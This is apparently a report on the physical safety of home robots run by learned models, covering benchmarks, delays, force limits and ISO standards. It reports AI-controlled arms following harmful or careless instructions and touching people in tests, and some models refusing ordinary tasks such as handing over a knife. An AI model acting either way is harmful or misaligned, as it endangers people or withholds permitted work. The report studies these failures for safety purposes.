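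A person is unfamiliar to a robot trained in empty kitchens. In *Tripwire*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a person's presence by adding a simulated person to 42 household tasks from an existing simulator. Each task had four versions, making 168 scenes. In these, the person blocked the robot's route, moved an object it needed, changed the state of something such as a fridge door, or simply chopped vegetables nearby. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the task without touching the person.

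All four learned controllers tested succeeded less than half as often when a person was in the scene. The strongest, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, succeeded in 61.9% of scenes without the person and 20.8% with them, and it touched the person in roughly half of all attempts. It did worst when the person moved an object it needed, and succeeded only 7.1% of the time. Even when the person worked nearby and left the robot's objects alone, it succeeded in only 23.8% of scenes.

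Most of the scenes used tasks from the simulator's pretraining set, so unfamiliar chores probably don't explain the drop. The person may have confused the controller by looking unfamiliar or by blocking the camera's view of objects, or the controller may have interpreted the images correctly but never learned to keep away from people. The success rates are consistent with any of these causes, which would need different remedies.

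The contact rate also doesn't measure injuries. Chen and colleagues counted a contact whenever boxes drawn around the robot's parts met a simplified outline of the person, so a brush against a sleeve counts as much as a blow to the head. They also deliberately made contact likely. In 113 scenes the person's spot was within 0.9 metres of a place where the robot would normally stand, and the person acted at awkward moments, for example just as the robot grasped something. Contact in real kitchens could be less frequent because a person would often step aside, or more frequent because several people, including toddlers, can be there at once.

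Chen and colleagues also had a real robot hang up a mug and a towel while someone blocked its arm or moved the target. The controller alone completed 1 of 40 trials. Adding a supervising model that could interrupt it raised this to 25 of 40. The trials tested how well the robot worked under interference, so they provide little evidence about how hard it would have hit anyone.

### Acting on old images

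Even a network that perceives everything correctly does so after a delay. *Faster and Better?* (2026), a study of methods for speeding up VLAs, reports that a call to π0.5, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, took 314 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics card and produced a chunk of 32 actions.

The robot then has to carry out the chunk, and the images behind it get older all the while. If the call takes t_model seconds and the robot executes k actions at a rate of f per second, the images are about

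t_model + k/f

seconds old by the end. At 20 actions per second, the rate in Chen and colleagues' simulator, running all 32 actions gives 0.31 + 1.6, or about 1.9 seconds. A hand reaching at one metre per second would have moved nearly two metres. Running only the first eight actions before taking new images cuts the age to about 0.7 seconds, at the price of calling the network four times as often. Many robots also send their images to a distant server because the larger models don't fit on board, and Poria and colleagues warn that this adds network delays and interruptions.

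*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren et al., 2026) tested how delay affects robots moving through simulated city streets. Eight general-purpose models each steered a robot along 36 routes with pedestrians, vehicles and slippery patches. In one version the city froze while the model was computing, and in the other it kept moving. The robots reached their destinations about equally often, in 91.3% of trips when the city froze and 94.1% when it kept moving. But collisions rose from 3.3 per trip in the frozen city to 40.7 in the moving one, and the share of trips with no collision, hazard or traffic violation fell from 19.8% to 0.7%.

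About 84% of the collisions in the moving city happened while the robot was waiting for its next command, so the twelvefold rise in collisions was mostly not caused by robots driving into people on the basis of old images. Collisions during the robot's own movements, where a stale image would matter most, nearly doubled from 3.3 to 6.4 per trip, although the instructions to the models also differed between the two versions. Real pedestrians would probably walk around a stationary robot, and a robot arm in a kitchen has different problems from a machine on a pavement.

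Raising the models' reasoning effort above the default did not solve this problem. In Xu and colleagues' tests, collisions during the robot's own movements fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per trip, but total collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 because the robot spent longer waiting. For one model, going from medium to higher effort increased the average response time from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds.

A second model that watches for danger also takes time to respond. In *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of detecting unsafe household actions in video, a system designed for speed took 3.1 seconds, compared with 6.25 seconds for a more conventional one. Chen and colleagues' supervisor was much faster because it used a small program and a compact model to check the scene, which took 0.24 seconds on average. A full decision by the larger model took 4.3 seconds. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second covers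 about 30 centimetres in 0.24 seconds and five metres in 4.3 seconds.

Evidence on timing is most limited for physical robots. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), which reviews the available tests, lists end-to-end timing on real robots as missing from current tests of timely safety responses. Such a test would have to measure the full time from when a hand appears in front of the camera to when the arm stops, because adding up the computing times leaves out the time the arm takes to brake.

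### Doing what it is told

A controller trained by imitation also learns to obey, because each instruction in the recordings comes with a demonstration of someone carrying it out. A network trained only on such pairs has no examples of refusing, so it treats "put the pan in my hands" as an ordinary request even if the pan has just come off the stove.

General-purpose models have had some training in refusing harmful requests, and developers have started to let them control robot arms directly. Such a model receives camera images and either picks each action itself or calls a VLA as a tool. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a real tabletop arm. Some instructions were harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone into water. Others were harmless but needed care, such as moving a cup past a laptop. In other tasks, something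 changed partway through, such as a cat jumping into a laundry basket while the arm was lifting a dumbbell to put in it.

| Model | Harmful runs in simulation (92 tasks, three runs each) | Harmful runs on the real arm (13 tasks, one run each) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 2 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% | 5 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 of 13 |
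| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% | 2 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 of 13 |

"Harmful" here includes wet electronics and near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, so the table does not mean that Grok 4.7 would injure people in 10 of 13 household jobs. Each task was run only once, and 2 of 13 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 45%, so the ranking of the better models is unreliable. The real-arm column leaves out GPT-6 Luna because the model moved the arm so unpredictably in preliminary trials that Zhu and colleagues considered it unsafe to continue.

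Some of the harm was unrelated to obedience, as when Grok 4.7 struck the table and hit its own wrist camera, or when GPT-6 Luna collided with people in simulation. The better models did moderately well at refusing instructions that were harmful in themselves, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 5.5 dropping the phone into a bowl of water. They did poorly on harmless instructions that needed a careful plan. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, carried a cup of milk directly over a power strip. This weakness is more worrying because a home robot will probably get many more careless instructions than malicious ones.

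Models that companies sell specifically for controlling robots did no better overall. Zhu and colleagues ran two of them on 13 adapted tasks in simulation. RoboAPI, from the company PokeBot, caused harm in 59% of runs, rarely refused a harmful instruction and never safely completed a task. Dream Labs' Dream-1 caused no harm but completed the task safely in only 28% of runs. It would not even put down a plate after being told that the user had a peanut allergy. Zhu and colleagues had adapted the setup for both models, which may have hurt their performance.

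A written safety policy and a separate model that checked each action lowered the harm rate for every general-purpose model that Zhu and colleagues tested. With these safeguards, four of the models had no harmful runs on the real arm. Thirteen harmless runs are encouraging, but a robot that causes harm in one task out of five would still complete thirteen runs without harm about 5% of the time.

### The knife, blade first

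*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced the ASIMOV tests, gives more examples of semantic hazards, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove, serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy and pointing a knife at a person.

Physical limits can fail to distinguish a safe knife handover from a dangerous one. A robot can present the handle or the blade first while moving at the same speed and keeping its hand at the same distance from the person, so the quantities in *ANNIE*'s definition can be identical in both cases. A T_critical large enough to rule out the dangerous handover would then rule out the safe one too. To tell them apart, the robot has to identify the knife, work out which end is sharp, and recognize that a person is about to grasp it.

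A model must keep accounting for a hazard after recognising it. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, a hand entered the basket where Gemini 4 Argon was about to put a knife, and the arm kept moving the knife above the hand. In another, the user mentioned a pear allergy and Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate in the next round. Such memory failures were rare.

Four of the five models tested on the real arm never safely handed a small knife to a real person, and often they didn't begin the task. In three trials with the added safeguards, the arm moved the knife far from the person's hand instead of handing it over. The same four models also failed to move a cleaver safely around a hand. In similar simulated scenes, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined. Simulations can therefore be misleading about how a model will behave around real people, although here these models were more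 cautious in the real trials.

Refusing protects the person, but a kitchen robot that won't pass a knife is not much use, so its maker will have a commercial reason to make it less cautious. The trials give little evidence of how often it would then offer the blade.

Other semantic hazards come from the robot's own limits. Jindal and colleagues gave models rules such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", showed them one of 164 images and asked them to point to the objects that met the rules. The models broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The best models most often misjudged what their gripper could hold, for example by choosing a grasp that would make an unbalanced object swing round. In a home, a heavy pan held this way could tip its contents over someone. Extra training on 200 examples gave one of Google's robotics models a lower violation rate than any of the general-purpose models,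 so some of this weakness is probably easy to fix. It is less clear whether the improvement carries over to hazards unlike those examples.

Timing matters for semantic hazards too. Hansen and Xu tested how precisely ER 2 finds key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. Its average error was 0.96 seconds. That may be tolerable with cold water, but stopping that late could overfill a small cup of hot coffee that someone is holding.

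### Training the network to avoid harm

Developers can also try to build caution into the VLA itself. SafeVLA, a method from 2025 that later work often uses for comparison, does this with reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves by trial and error. At each step t the robot earns a reward r_t for progress on its task and incurs a cost c_t if something unsafe happens, such as a collision. *SafeDojo* (2026), a successor that predicts future costs with a learned video model, describes the standard approach as maximising reward under constraints on cost:

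maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over many attempts, and d is the average cost per attempt that the developer is willing to accept. Training usually turns this limit into a price. The developer maximises

E[Σ r_t] − λ (E[Σ c_t] − d),

and adjusts the price λ along the way. When the average cost is above d, λ rises and unsafe behaviour becomes more expensive. When the cost is below d, λ falls towards zero and the robot can take more risks to finish its task. This is an improvement on pure imitation, because unsafe events now appear in the objective.

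A robot can have a low average cost and still cause severe accidents. Suppose that lightly bumping someone has a cost of 1, breaking someone's wrist has a cost of 100, and d is 0.1. A robot that bumps someone in one task out of ten has an average cost of 0.1. So does a robot that never bumps anyone but breaks a wrist in one task out of a thousand. Both satisfy the constraint. If 10,000 robots of the second kind each did 20 tasks a day, they would break 200 wrists a day.

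More generally, if the average cost is at most d, the chance that a single task costs C or more is at most d/C. This is Markov's inequality, and the average alone guarantees nothing stronger. Lowering d tightens the bound in proportion, but the bound reaches zero only when d does, and a robot can most easily keep its cost at zero by never moving. A developer could instead limit the average cost of the worst 1% of attempts. This targets the most serious accidents, but those occur least often in training, so the estimate of their average cost would be poor.

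The average penalty also depends on which situations occur in training. If no simulated child crawls under the arm, the average includes no penalty for hitting one. The developer has to define the penalties too, and if they cover only collisions, the robot can pour tea on someone without being penalized.

Later researchers have criticised the approach on similar grounds. *VLSA* (2025) objects that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft objective, with no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that penalties on expected cost often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. It instead trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current situation. Training pursues the reward when the robot can stay safe, and concentrates on returning to safety when the robot is close to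 losing that ability.

Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reports an average of 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA and a task success rate 0.13 higher. The gain in both suggests that SafeVLA was giving up some performance without getting safety in return. Still, 43% of SafeVLA's safety cost remains, and the boundary between safe and unsafe is a neural network's estimate. That network is trained on scores from a vision-language model that rates scenes against a written rubric, so the scores can cover semantic hazards as well as collisions. But if the rating model fails to detect that a knife is being offered blade first, the robot learns that this is safe.

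## How hard a robot may touch a person

Engineers can protect people in two ways that don't depend on what a network has learned. Power and force limiting lets the robot touch people but keeps the contact gentle. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot before anyone can reach it. Both come from industrial robotics. Until recently, the main text on them was ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from which Huang and colleagues took their definition of a dangerous movement.

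### Collaborative applications

The international standards body ISO (2025) dropped the term "collaborative robot" when it revised ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots, and moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into it. Companies often sell light, rounded arms under that name, which suggests that the arm itself is safe to stand beside. Under the new edition, engineers can validate only an application as collaborative. An application includes the arm, the gripper, the objects the robot handles, the task program and the machinery around it. ANSI, the US standards institute, describes an American version that came out in October 2025 and makes the same change.

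The new wording makes sense because a weak arm can hold a dangerous object. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether an application is acceptable if a weak robot is handling a knife. The blade could cut someone even if the arm were too weak to bruise them. An American report on test methods, listed by StandICT.eu, similarly says that a force-limited robot is not safe "out of the box", because it is only one component of an application.

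### Clamping and brief impact

The acceptable force depends on whether the person can move away. In a brief impact, or transient contact, a robot's arm knocks a hand or shoulder, which moves back with the blow. In clamping, or quasi-static contact, the arm presses a body part against something solid, such as a table, and the person can't pull free. Clamping is more dangerous because the force lasts. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the limits as 280 newtons (N) in the first half-second of contact and 140 N after that, which is about the weight of a 14 kg suitcase.

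ISO/TS 15066 sets a limit for each region of the body, along with a stiffness and an effective mass that engineers use to work out a safe speed. These are some of its values.

| Body region | Clamping limit | Brief-impact limit | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | None given | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Face | 65 N | None given | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
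| Upper arm | 150 N | 300 N | 30 N/mm | 3 kg |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |

For most of the body, the force limit for a brief impact is twice the limit for clamping. This higher limit does not apply to the head, and designers must prevent contact with the head wherever reasonably practicable. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact with moving machine parts in general, covers the body only up to the shoulders.

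There are also limits on pressure (force divided by contact area). IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, says force limits usually matter for broad or padded surfaces, while pressure limits matter particularly for sharp-edged tools and workpieces.

### The pain study

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, funded by Germany's statutory accident insurers. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, tested 57 men and 43 women, all healthy and aged 18 to 66, 40 of whom worked in the metal industry. A machine pressed a square probe with rounded edges, about 1.9 cm² in area, against 29 places on the body. The force rose by 5 N per second at most of these places, and by 2 N per second at the temple, jaw and neck muscle. When the pressure turned into barely noticeable pain, the volunteer pressed a button and the probe withdrew. The researchers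 measured each place three times.

The median volunteer felt pain at 15 N on the chewing muscle and at 58 N on the tip of the index finger. Individuals varied a lot. On the fingertip, the most sensitive tenth felt pain at 35 N or less, and the least sensitive tenth at 102 N or more. (The allegation that Figure 02 hit with twenty times the force of the pain threshold could therefore mean 300 N or nearly 1,200 N, depending on the body part.)

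In 12,047 measurements, the probe caused 16 small bruises on ten people, and none of them appeared after the first press. Pain therefore seems to come before injury in healthy adults, so a limit near the pain threshold leaves some margin. Contact within the limit can still hurt, because ISO/TS 15066 sets its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds. About three quarters of the volunteers would already have felt pain at the limit.

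The force limits in the table are well above 15 N and 58 N because they apply to blunt surfaces, which spread the load. The evidence for these limits is weaker. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) calls most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 preliminary because they come from unverified data in a literature survey. The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2019) found few usable studies of impacts, and ISO/TS 15066 gets its impact limits by multiplying the clamping limits by a scaling factor. The Mainz measurements don't cover impacts, because the probe took about 12 seconds to reach the median fingertip threshold.

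Researchers have since filled part of this gap. In impact tests for the insurers, Fraunhofer IFF produced limits for 21 body parts, and DGUV (2018), the insurers' association, reports that the limits estimated for untested parts appear conservative enough. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, also from DGUV, says the standards committees have the new results and will consider them in the next revision. Other results are harder to combine. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial with 37 people, found that thresholds differed considerably between studies because each used different contact conditions.

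The larger gap is in who was tested. Muttray and colleagues at Mainz excluded children, pregnant women, people with osteoporosis, clotting disorders or chronic pain, and anyone taking blood thinners or painkillers. They warn that their results don't readily transfer to people who are ill. They also didn't test the eyes, the larynx or women's breasts, for medical reasons or because these areas are sensitive, or the feet, because workers wear safety shoes.

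These choices were reasonable for a study of factory work. But a robot in a kitchen may touch a toddler or a grandmother with brittle bones who takes a blood thinner, and the study has no data on either. The later studies don't help much, partly because they tested only men. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men, and Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 healthy men. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, from 2026, used 11 men because the funder wanted to exclude differences between the sexes. Muttray and colleagues had found lower force thresholds in women at every place on the body they compared.

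### From a force to a speed

A force limit doesn't directly tell an engineer how fast the arm may move. ISO/TS 15066 gets from one to the other by treating the body part as a mass on a spring. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) sets out the reasoning. Compressing a spring of stiffness k until it pushes back with force F takes an energy of F²/2k. The specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which all the kinetic energy of the relative motion goes into the body part. Setting the two energies equal gives

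½ μv² = F²/2k, and therefore v = F / √(μk).

Here v is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person, and μ is the reduced mass of the pair:

1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.

The effective mass of the body part is m_H. The robot's effective mass is m_R = M/2 + m_L, where M is the total mass of its moving parts and m_L is the payload.

Take an arm with 10 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg payload, so that m_R is 7 kg. If it hits someone's chest, μ is (40 × 7)/(40 + 7), or about 6.0 kg. The stiffness of 25 N/mm is 25,000 N/m, and the speed limit is

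v = 280 / √(5.96 × 25,000) ≈ 0.73 m/s.

At that speed the chest absorbs about 1.6 joules, roughly the energy of a 160-gram apple after a one-metre fall. For a hand, μ is only 0.55 kg and the limit is about 1.4 m/s. The hand is stiffer than the chest, but it is so light that the robot arm pushes it aside.

If the hand is resting on a counter, it can't move away, so it behaves as if m_H were infinite, and μ becomes the full 7 kg. The speed limit falls to 280 / √(7 × 75,000), or about 0.39 m/s, less than a third of the limit for a free hand. The arm also has to reduce its force to 140 N within half a second.

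The formula is an approximation because an arm's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of the blow, and M/2 includes neither. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a more accurate method that calculates the mass for each posture of the arm, but the method assumes that the person is standing still and that the engineer knows the person's posture and the critical point of contact.

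Engineers also measure the force and pressure of a robot's contact. Sirris, a Belgian technology centre, recommends testing every robot cell. The *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), from IFA, the German insurers' research institute, gives an example in which a robot could hit a worker's hands and arms. The integrator, the company that installs the robot, has it strike a measuring device whose spring and pad imitate flesh. For the hand, the readings must stay within 250 N and 205 N/cm². For the arm, the integrator uses a softer device, and the limits are 150 N and 145 N/cm². If a reading is too high, the integrator can lower the robot's monitored speed and repeat the test until it passes, then record that speed in the risk assessment.

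This works well for a known workplace, provided people do it. According to IFA, earlier studies found that many installations exceeded the limits unnecessarily because someone had set the safety parameters incorrectly.

### Keeping a distance

Speed and separation monitoring avoids contact with a moving robot altogether. A laser scanner or another sensor tracks how close people are, and the robot has to stop before anyone can reach it. The minimum distance is

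S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

- S_h is how far the person can move while the system reacts and the robot brakes.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts braking.
- S_s is how far it moves while braking.
- C allows for a body part, such as an outstretched arm, that gets past the sensor's detection boundary before the sensor registers it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
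- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

Suppose a robot arm moves towards someone at 1 m/s, the system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. Engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s, so S_h is 1.6 × 0.5, or 0.80 m. S_r is 1 × 0.1, or 0.10 m. With steady braking, S_s is half of 1 × 0.4, or 0.20 m. If we take 0.20 m for C, 0.10 m for Z_d and 0.02 m for Z_r, the total is 1.42 m.

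The person's own movement accounts for more than half of this distance, so a shorter stopping time reduces it a lot. If the arm slows to 0.5 m/s and brakes just as hard, it stops in 0.2 seconds and the distance falls to 0.90 m. A robot can therefore keep working as someone approaches, as long as it slows down in time.

The sensor needs a fast connection to the brakes, separate from the robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model. The model's images can become 1.9 seconds old during a long chunk of movements. If the robot relied on the model to detect people, using that delay as the reaction time in the same calculation would raise S to about 6.1 m, which is longer than most kitchens.

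ISO 10218-2 gives its contact limits in an informative annex, which offers guidance, but its annex on separation distance is normative, so anyone claiming to follow the standard has to apply it.

### When nobody can list the loads and paths

Huang and colleagues write that robots in living spaces used to be safe because their motors were weak and slow, engineers programmed their paths to avoid people, and their tasks were simple. A generalist robot can still have weak motors, but it plans its own path and its owner chooses the tasks. An integrator can no longer specify the application, because there is no list of workpieces and no task program to inspect.

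The payload is the easiest part to fix. Suppose the integrator approved the arm in the example at 0.73 m/s, and it then picks up a full pot that raises the payload from 2 kg to 6 kg. At that speed, the arm would hit someone's chest with a force of about 340 N instead of 280 N. The maker can avoid this by calculating the speed limit for the heaviest load the arm can lift, which lowers the limit to about 0.60 m/s.

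Shape is a harder problem, because a sharp edge can cut someone at a force far below every limit in the table. A robot arm might press a knife edge against a finger with only 10 N, about the weight of a litre of water. If the edge is a tenth of a millimetre wide and touches the skin along one centimetre, the pressure is 1,000 N/cm². The median volunteer in Mainz felt pain on the fingertip at a peak pressure of 185 N/cm². Real blades are much thinner, so the pressure would be higher. An engineer can round off the gripper and exclude sharp parts from a factory cell, but a robot in a kitchen may pick up a sharp object, such as a fork, that it has never handled before.

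A robot's path determines which body part it hits and whether there is something solid behind that body part. In a fixed cell, an integrator can find where the arm passes close to a shelf and test it there. The route of a robot run by a vision-language-action (VLA) model changes with what its cameras see, so there is no fixed place to test. An arm at the height of an adult's waist is also at the height of a small child's face, where no brief-impact limit applies.

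ISO wrote ISO 10218-2 for workplaces where everyone near the robot is a working adult. The standard excludes consumer products, applications open to the public, and loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids or molten metal. A maker can apply its limits to a home robot, but meeting them would not show that the robot is safe for the people who live in the home.

### Limits that hold for every task

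A maker could argue that it doesn't need to know the task, because the robot's conventional controller can cap speed and force regardless of the VLA's output. The maker can set those caps for the worst case, with the heaviest load, the most sensitive body part and a hand trapped against a counter. ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), the companion standard for the robot itself, includes a similar measure, a test of the maximum force that Class I robots can apply.

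A cap on how hard a robot can touch a person is good protection against blows and crushing by the robot's own surfaces. If the cap works, it protects people equally well whether the model's output is good or bad, and nobody has to predict which tasks the owner will request. How reliably the cap must work is a separate question.

Lower force limits make a robot slower. Suppose the maker wants even a blow to an adult's face to stay within the 65 N clamping limit. ISO/TS 15066 doesn't approve such blows, but its formula gives a rough estimate of the maximum speed. With m_R still at 7 kg, that is about 0.14 m/s, one fifth of the limit for the chest. If the arm has to travel three metres for each of 40 items in a dishwasher, the movement alone takes about 14 minutes, compared with less than three at the chest limit. An owner who is out at work may not mind, but a warehouse that pays for a robot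 by the number of boxes it moves probably would, so universal caps look more practical in homes than in logistics.

A low force limit also causes problems, because opening a stuck drawer, scrubbing a pan and loosening a lid all require firm force. A force sensor can give the same reading for a stuck drawer as for a finger trapped in the drawer, so a robot that gives way whenever it meets resistance will fail at some ordinary chores.

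*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* points out that most force-limiting methods are designed as if contact were always possible, so they slow the robot even when people are far away. Some researchers propose that the robot work fast under separation monitoring when nobody is near and slowly under force limiting when somebody is. This recovers much of the lost speed in an empty room, but safety then depends on sensors that can detect people who are hard to see, such as a toddler behind a sofa. In a small flat, the robot would still spend much of its time in the slow mode.

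Limits on a robot's speed and force do little to protect people from semantic hazards, which depend on what the robot is handling, such as hot tea. A humanoid can also fall on someone even if its arms are barely moving.

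## Why safety functions are kept outside the learned model

A safety function is a function of a machine whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Examples include an emergency stop and a cap on a robot arm's speed. If the device that enforces the speed cap breaks, the arm can swing as fast as its motors allow, and perhaps nobody will notice until it hits someone. ISO 13849-1, a widely used international standard, grades how reliably a machine's safety functions work. Most robots need a grade that is very hard to demonstrate for a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

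### Dangerous failures per hour

Suppose an emergency-stop button cuts the motors' power through a relay. If the wire to the button snaps, the relay opens and the robot stops needlessly but safely. If the relay's contacts weld together, the robot works normally until someone presses the button and it fails to stop. ISO 13849-1 counts only failures like the welded relay, and sets the performance level (PL) by how many occur per hour on average.

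| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them on one robot running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

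PL d means that if 114 robots ran all year and their owners replaced worn parts on schedule, about one robot at most would lose the safety function that year. A relay doesn't have to last 114 years to meet this requirement. Losing the function could lead to an injury only if someone needed it while it was broken.

Designers get to the higher levels with better parts, duplicate parts and self-tests. Doug Nix, a Canadian machine-safety consultant, summarised the designs that ISO recognises in a 2023 talk. The simplest have one channel, meaning a single chain of sensor, logic and switch. Category 2 adds automatic tests of that chain. Categories 3 and 4 have tests and two channels, either of which can stop the machine alone. The measure of how good the tests are is diagnostic coverage,

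DC = λ_DD / λ_D,

where λ_D is the rate of all dangerous failures and λ_DD is the rate of those that the tests detect. Categories 2 and 3 need at least 60%, and Category 4 needs 99%.

Two channels are not much use without the tests. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 30 years on average. If nobody notices the first failure, the robot may run for years on the remaining channel. If a test detects the failure within an hour and stops the robot, protection is lost only when both channels fail within the same hour, which by chance alone would happen about 3 times in 100 billion hours. Real pairs fail together more often because a single cause, such as a power surge, can disable both.

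This arithmetic covers random hardware failures. A software bug is present from the start and causes the same error whenever the same conditions come up. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and fixing it requires changing the design or how people build or use the machine. ISO 13849-1 deals with bugs mainly by controlling how people write the code. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), designers must specify what triggers each safety function, what the machine must then do, and how quickly, and then check every stage of the software against that specification.

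A VLA that fails to detect a hand has also failed systematically. Its computer may be working perfectly, and a duplicate computer running the same network would miss the same hand. There is no specification to check the network against, because it was trained on recordings.

ISO 13849-1 permits AI in safety functions, but its software chapter has no requirements specific to AI. Nix objected that ISO had allowed machine learning without giving guidance on how to use or validate it.

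### What ISO 10218-1 requires

ISO 10218-1:2025, the standard for the industrial robot itself, uses these grades. The 2011 edition required PL d with two channels for every robot. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), written for Italy's workplace accident insurer, describes them.

A Class I robot has at most 10 kg of moving parts, moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second and exerts no more than 50 newtons (N) of force, roughly the weight of five litres of water. The robot has to be physically incapable of exceeding these values, so a software limit on a stronger arm doesn't count. Its safety functions need only PL b. Every other robot is Class II, and its safety functions need PL d with two channels, an equivalent grade on a parallel scale, or fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures per 10 million hours.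 A single tested channel can now be enough if its failure rate is that low.

Ferraro and colleagues write that 50 N is below the Mainz study's pain limits for every part of the body. That is true of the published force limits, but the median volunteer felt pain at 15 N when a small probe pressed on the chewing muscle, so a Class I robot could still hurt someone's face.

Few generalist robots will qualify as Class I. If a robot's base moves, the mass of the base counts too, so mobile robots will mostly be Class II. The latest Digit can carry 50 pounds, according to Claims Journal, and just holding up that load takes more than 220 N of force.

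The companion standard for complete installations, ISO 10218-2, goes function by function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives these default levels.

| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous machine functions when someone presses the button | PL c |
| Protective stop | Stops them automatically, for example when someone breaks a light beam | PL d |
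| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop when someone releases a hand-held switch | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres per second | PL d |

The emergency stop probably has the lower level because it is a backup that depends on a person noticing the danger. Designers can choose other levels if they do a fuller risk assessment.

ISO 10218-1 has a binding annex on safety functions. In an interview before the standard was published, two specialists at the automation company KEBA described the annex as a list of which functions are mandatory and which are optional (KEBA, *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, 2024). The standard covers functions such as monitoring speed and standstill, restricting where the arm can go, and limiting its stopping time and distance. For collaborative applications, it also sets requirements for speed and separation monitoring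 and for power and force limiting.

None of the clause headings in ISO 10218-1 mentions machine learning, although one covers cybersecurity. The Slovak standards office's preview, *Robotics* (ÚNMS SR, 2025), lists more than two dozen companion standards that users must apply, on subjects from hot surfaces to safety signs, and none of them is about AI. One of them, ISO 13849-1, has no requirements for learned safety functions, so citing it adds none to ISO 10218-1.

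This omission is reasonable for the controller that chooses the robot's movements, since a working speed limit applies whatever that controller does. The omission matters when the network performs a safety function, for example when the robot relies on it to detect people and stop.

### Three million hours

A maker might hope to show by testing that a VLA is as reliable as PL d requires. As with injuries, n hours without a dangerous failure can rule out only rates above about 3/n. To get that below one in a million, the test needs

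n = 3 / 0.000001 = 3,000,000 hours,

or about 340 years for one robot running day and night. If one dangerous failure happens along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

Digit has operated for 65,000 hours, nearly all of them behind barriers. Even if it had no dangerous failures in that time, the upper bound on its dangerous failure rate would be about 4.6 in 100,000 per hour. That is 46 times the highest rate allowed for PL d, and would support only PL a, the lowest level.

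A big company could log three million hours in 125 days by running a thousand robots around the clock. It is harder to make those hours a useful test, because an arm alone in a kitchen all night has no chance to overlook anyone. Suppose people come within its reach ten times an hour. To stay within one dangerous failure per million hours, the model can get only one encounter in ten million wrong. If it handled 99.9% of them safely, it would fail dangerously about once every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times too often.

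The maker would also need to detect every dangerous failure, including those where a person happened to step away in time. Something other than the model would have to protect the people in the test, because nobody would yet know whether the model is safe.

All the hours also have to come from the same model. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety (also published by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), explains why a small update is a problem. In ordinary safety software, each measure against a risk is usually separate enough to test alone. A neural network mixes these measures together, so training it to avoid one danger can change how it handles another. A VLA trained to slow down near toddlers could therefore get worse at noticing an adult's hand. Most of the old evidence probably still applies after a small update, but it's hard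 to say how much. To be certain, a company that updates its model every month has to start collecting hours again after each update.

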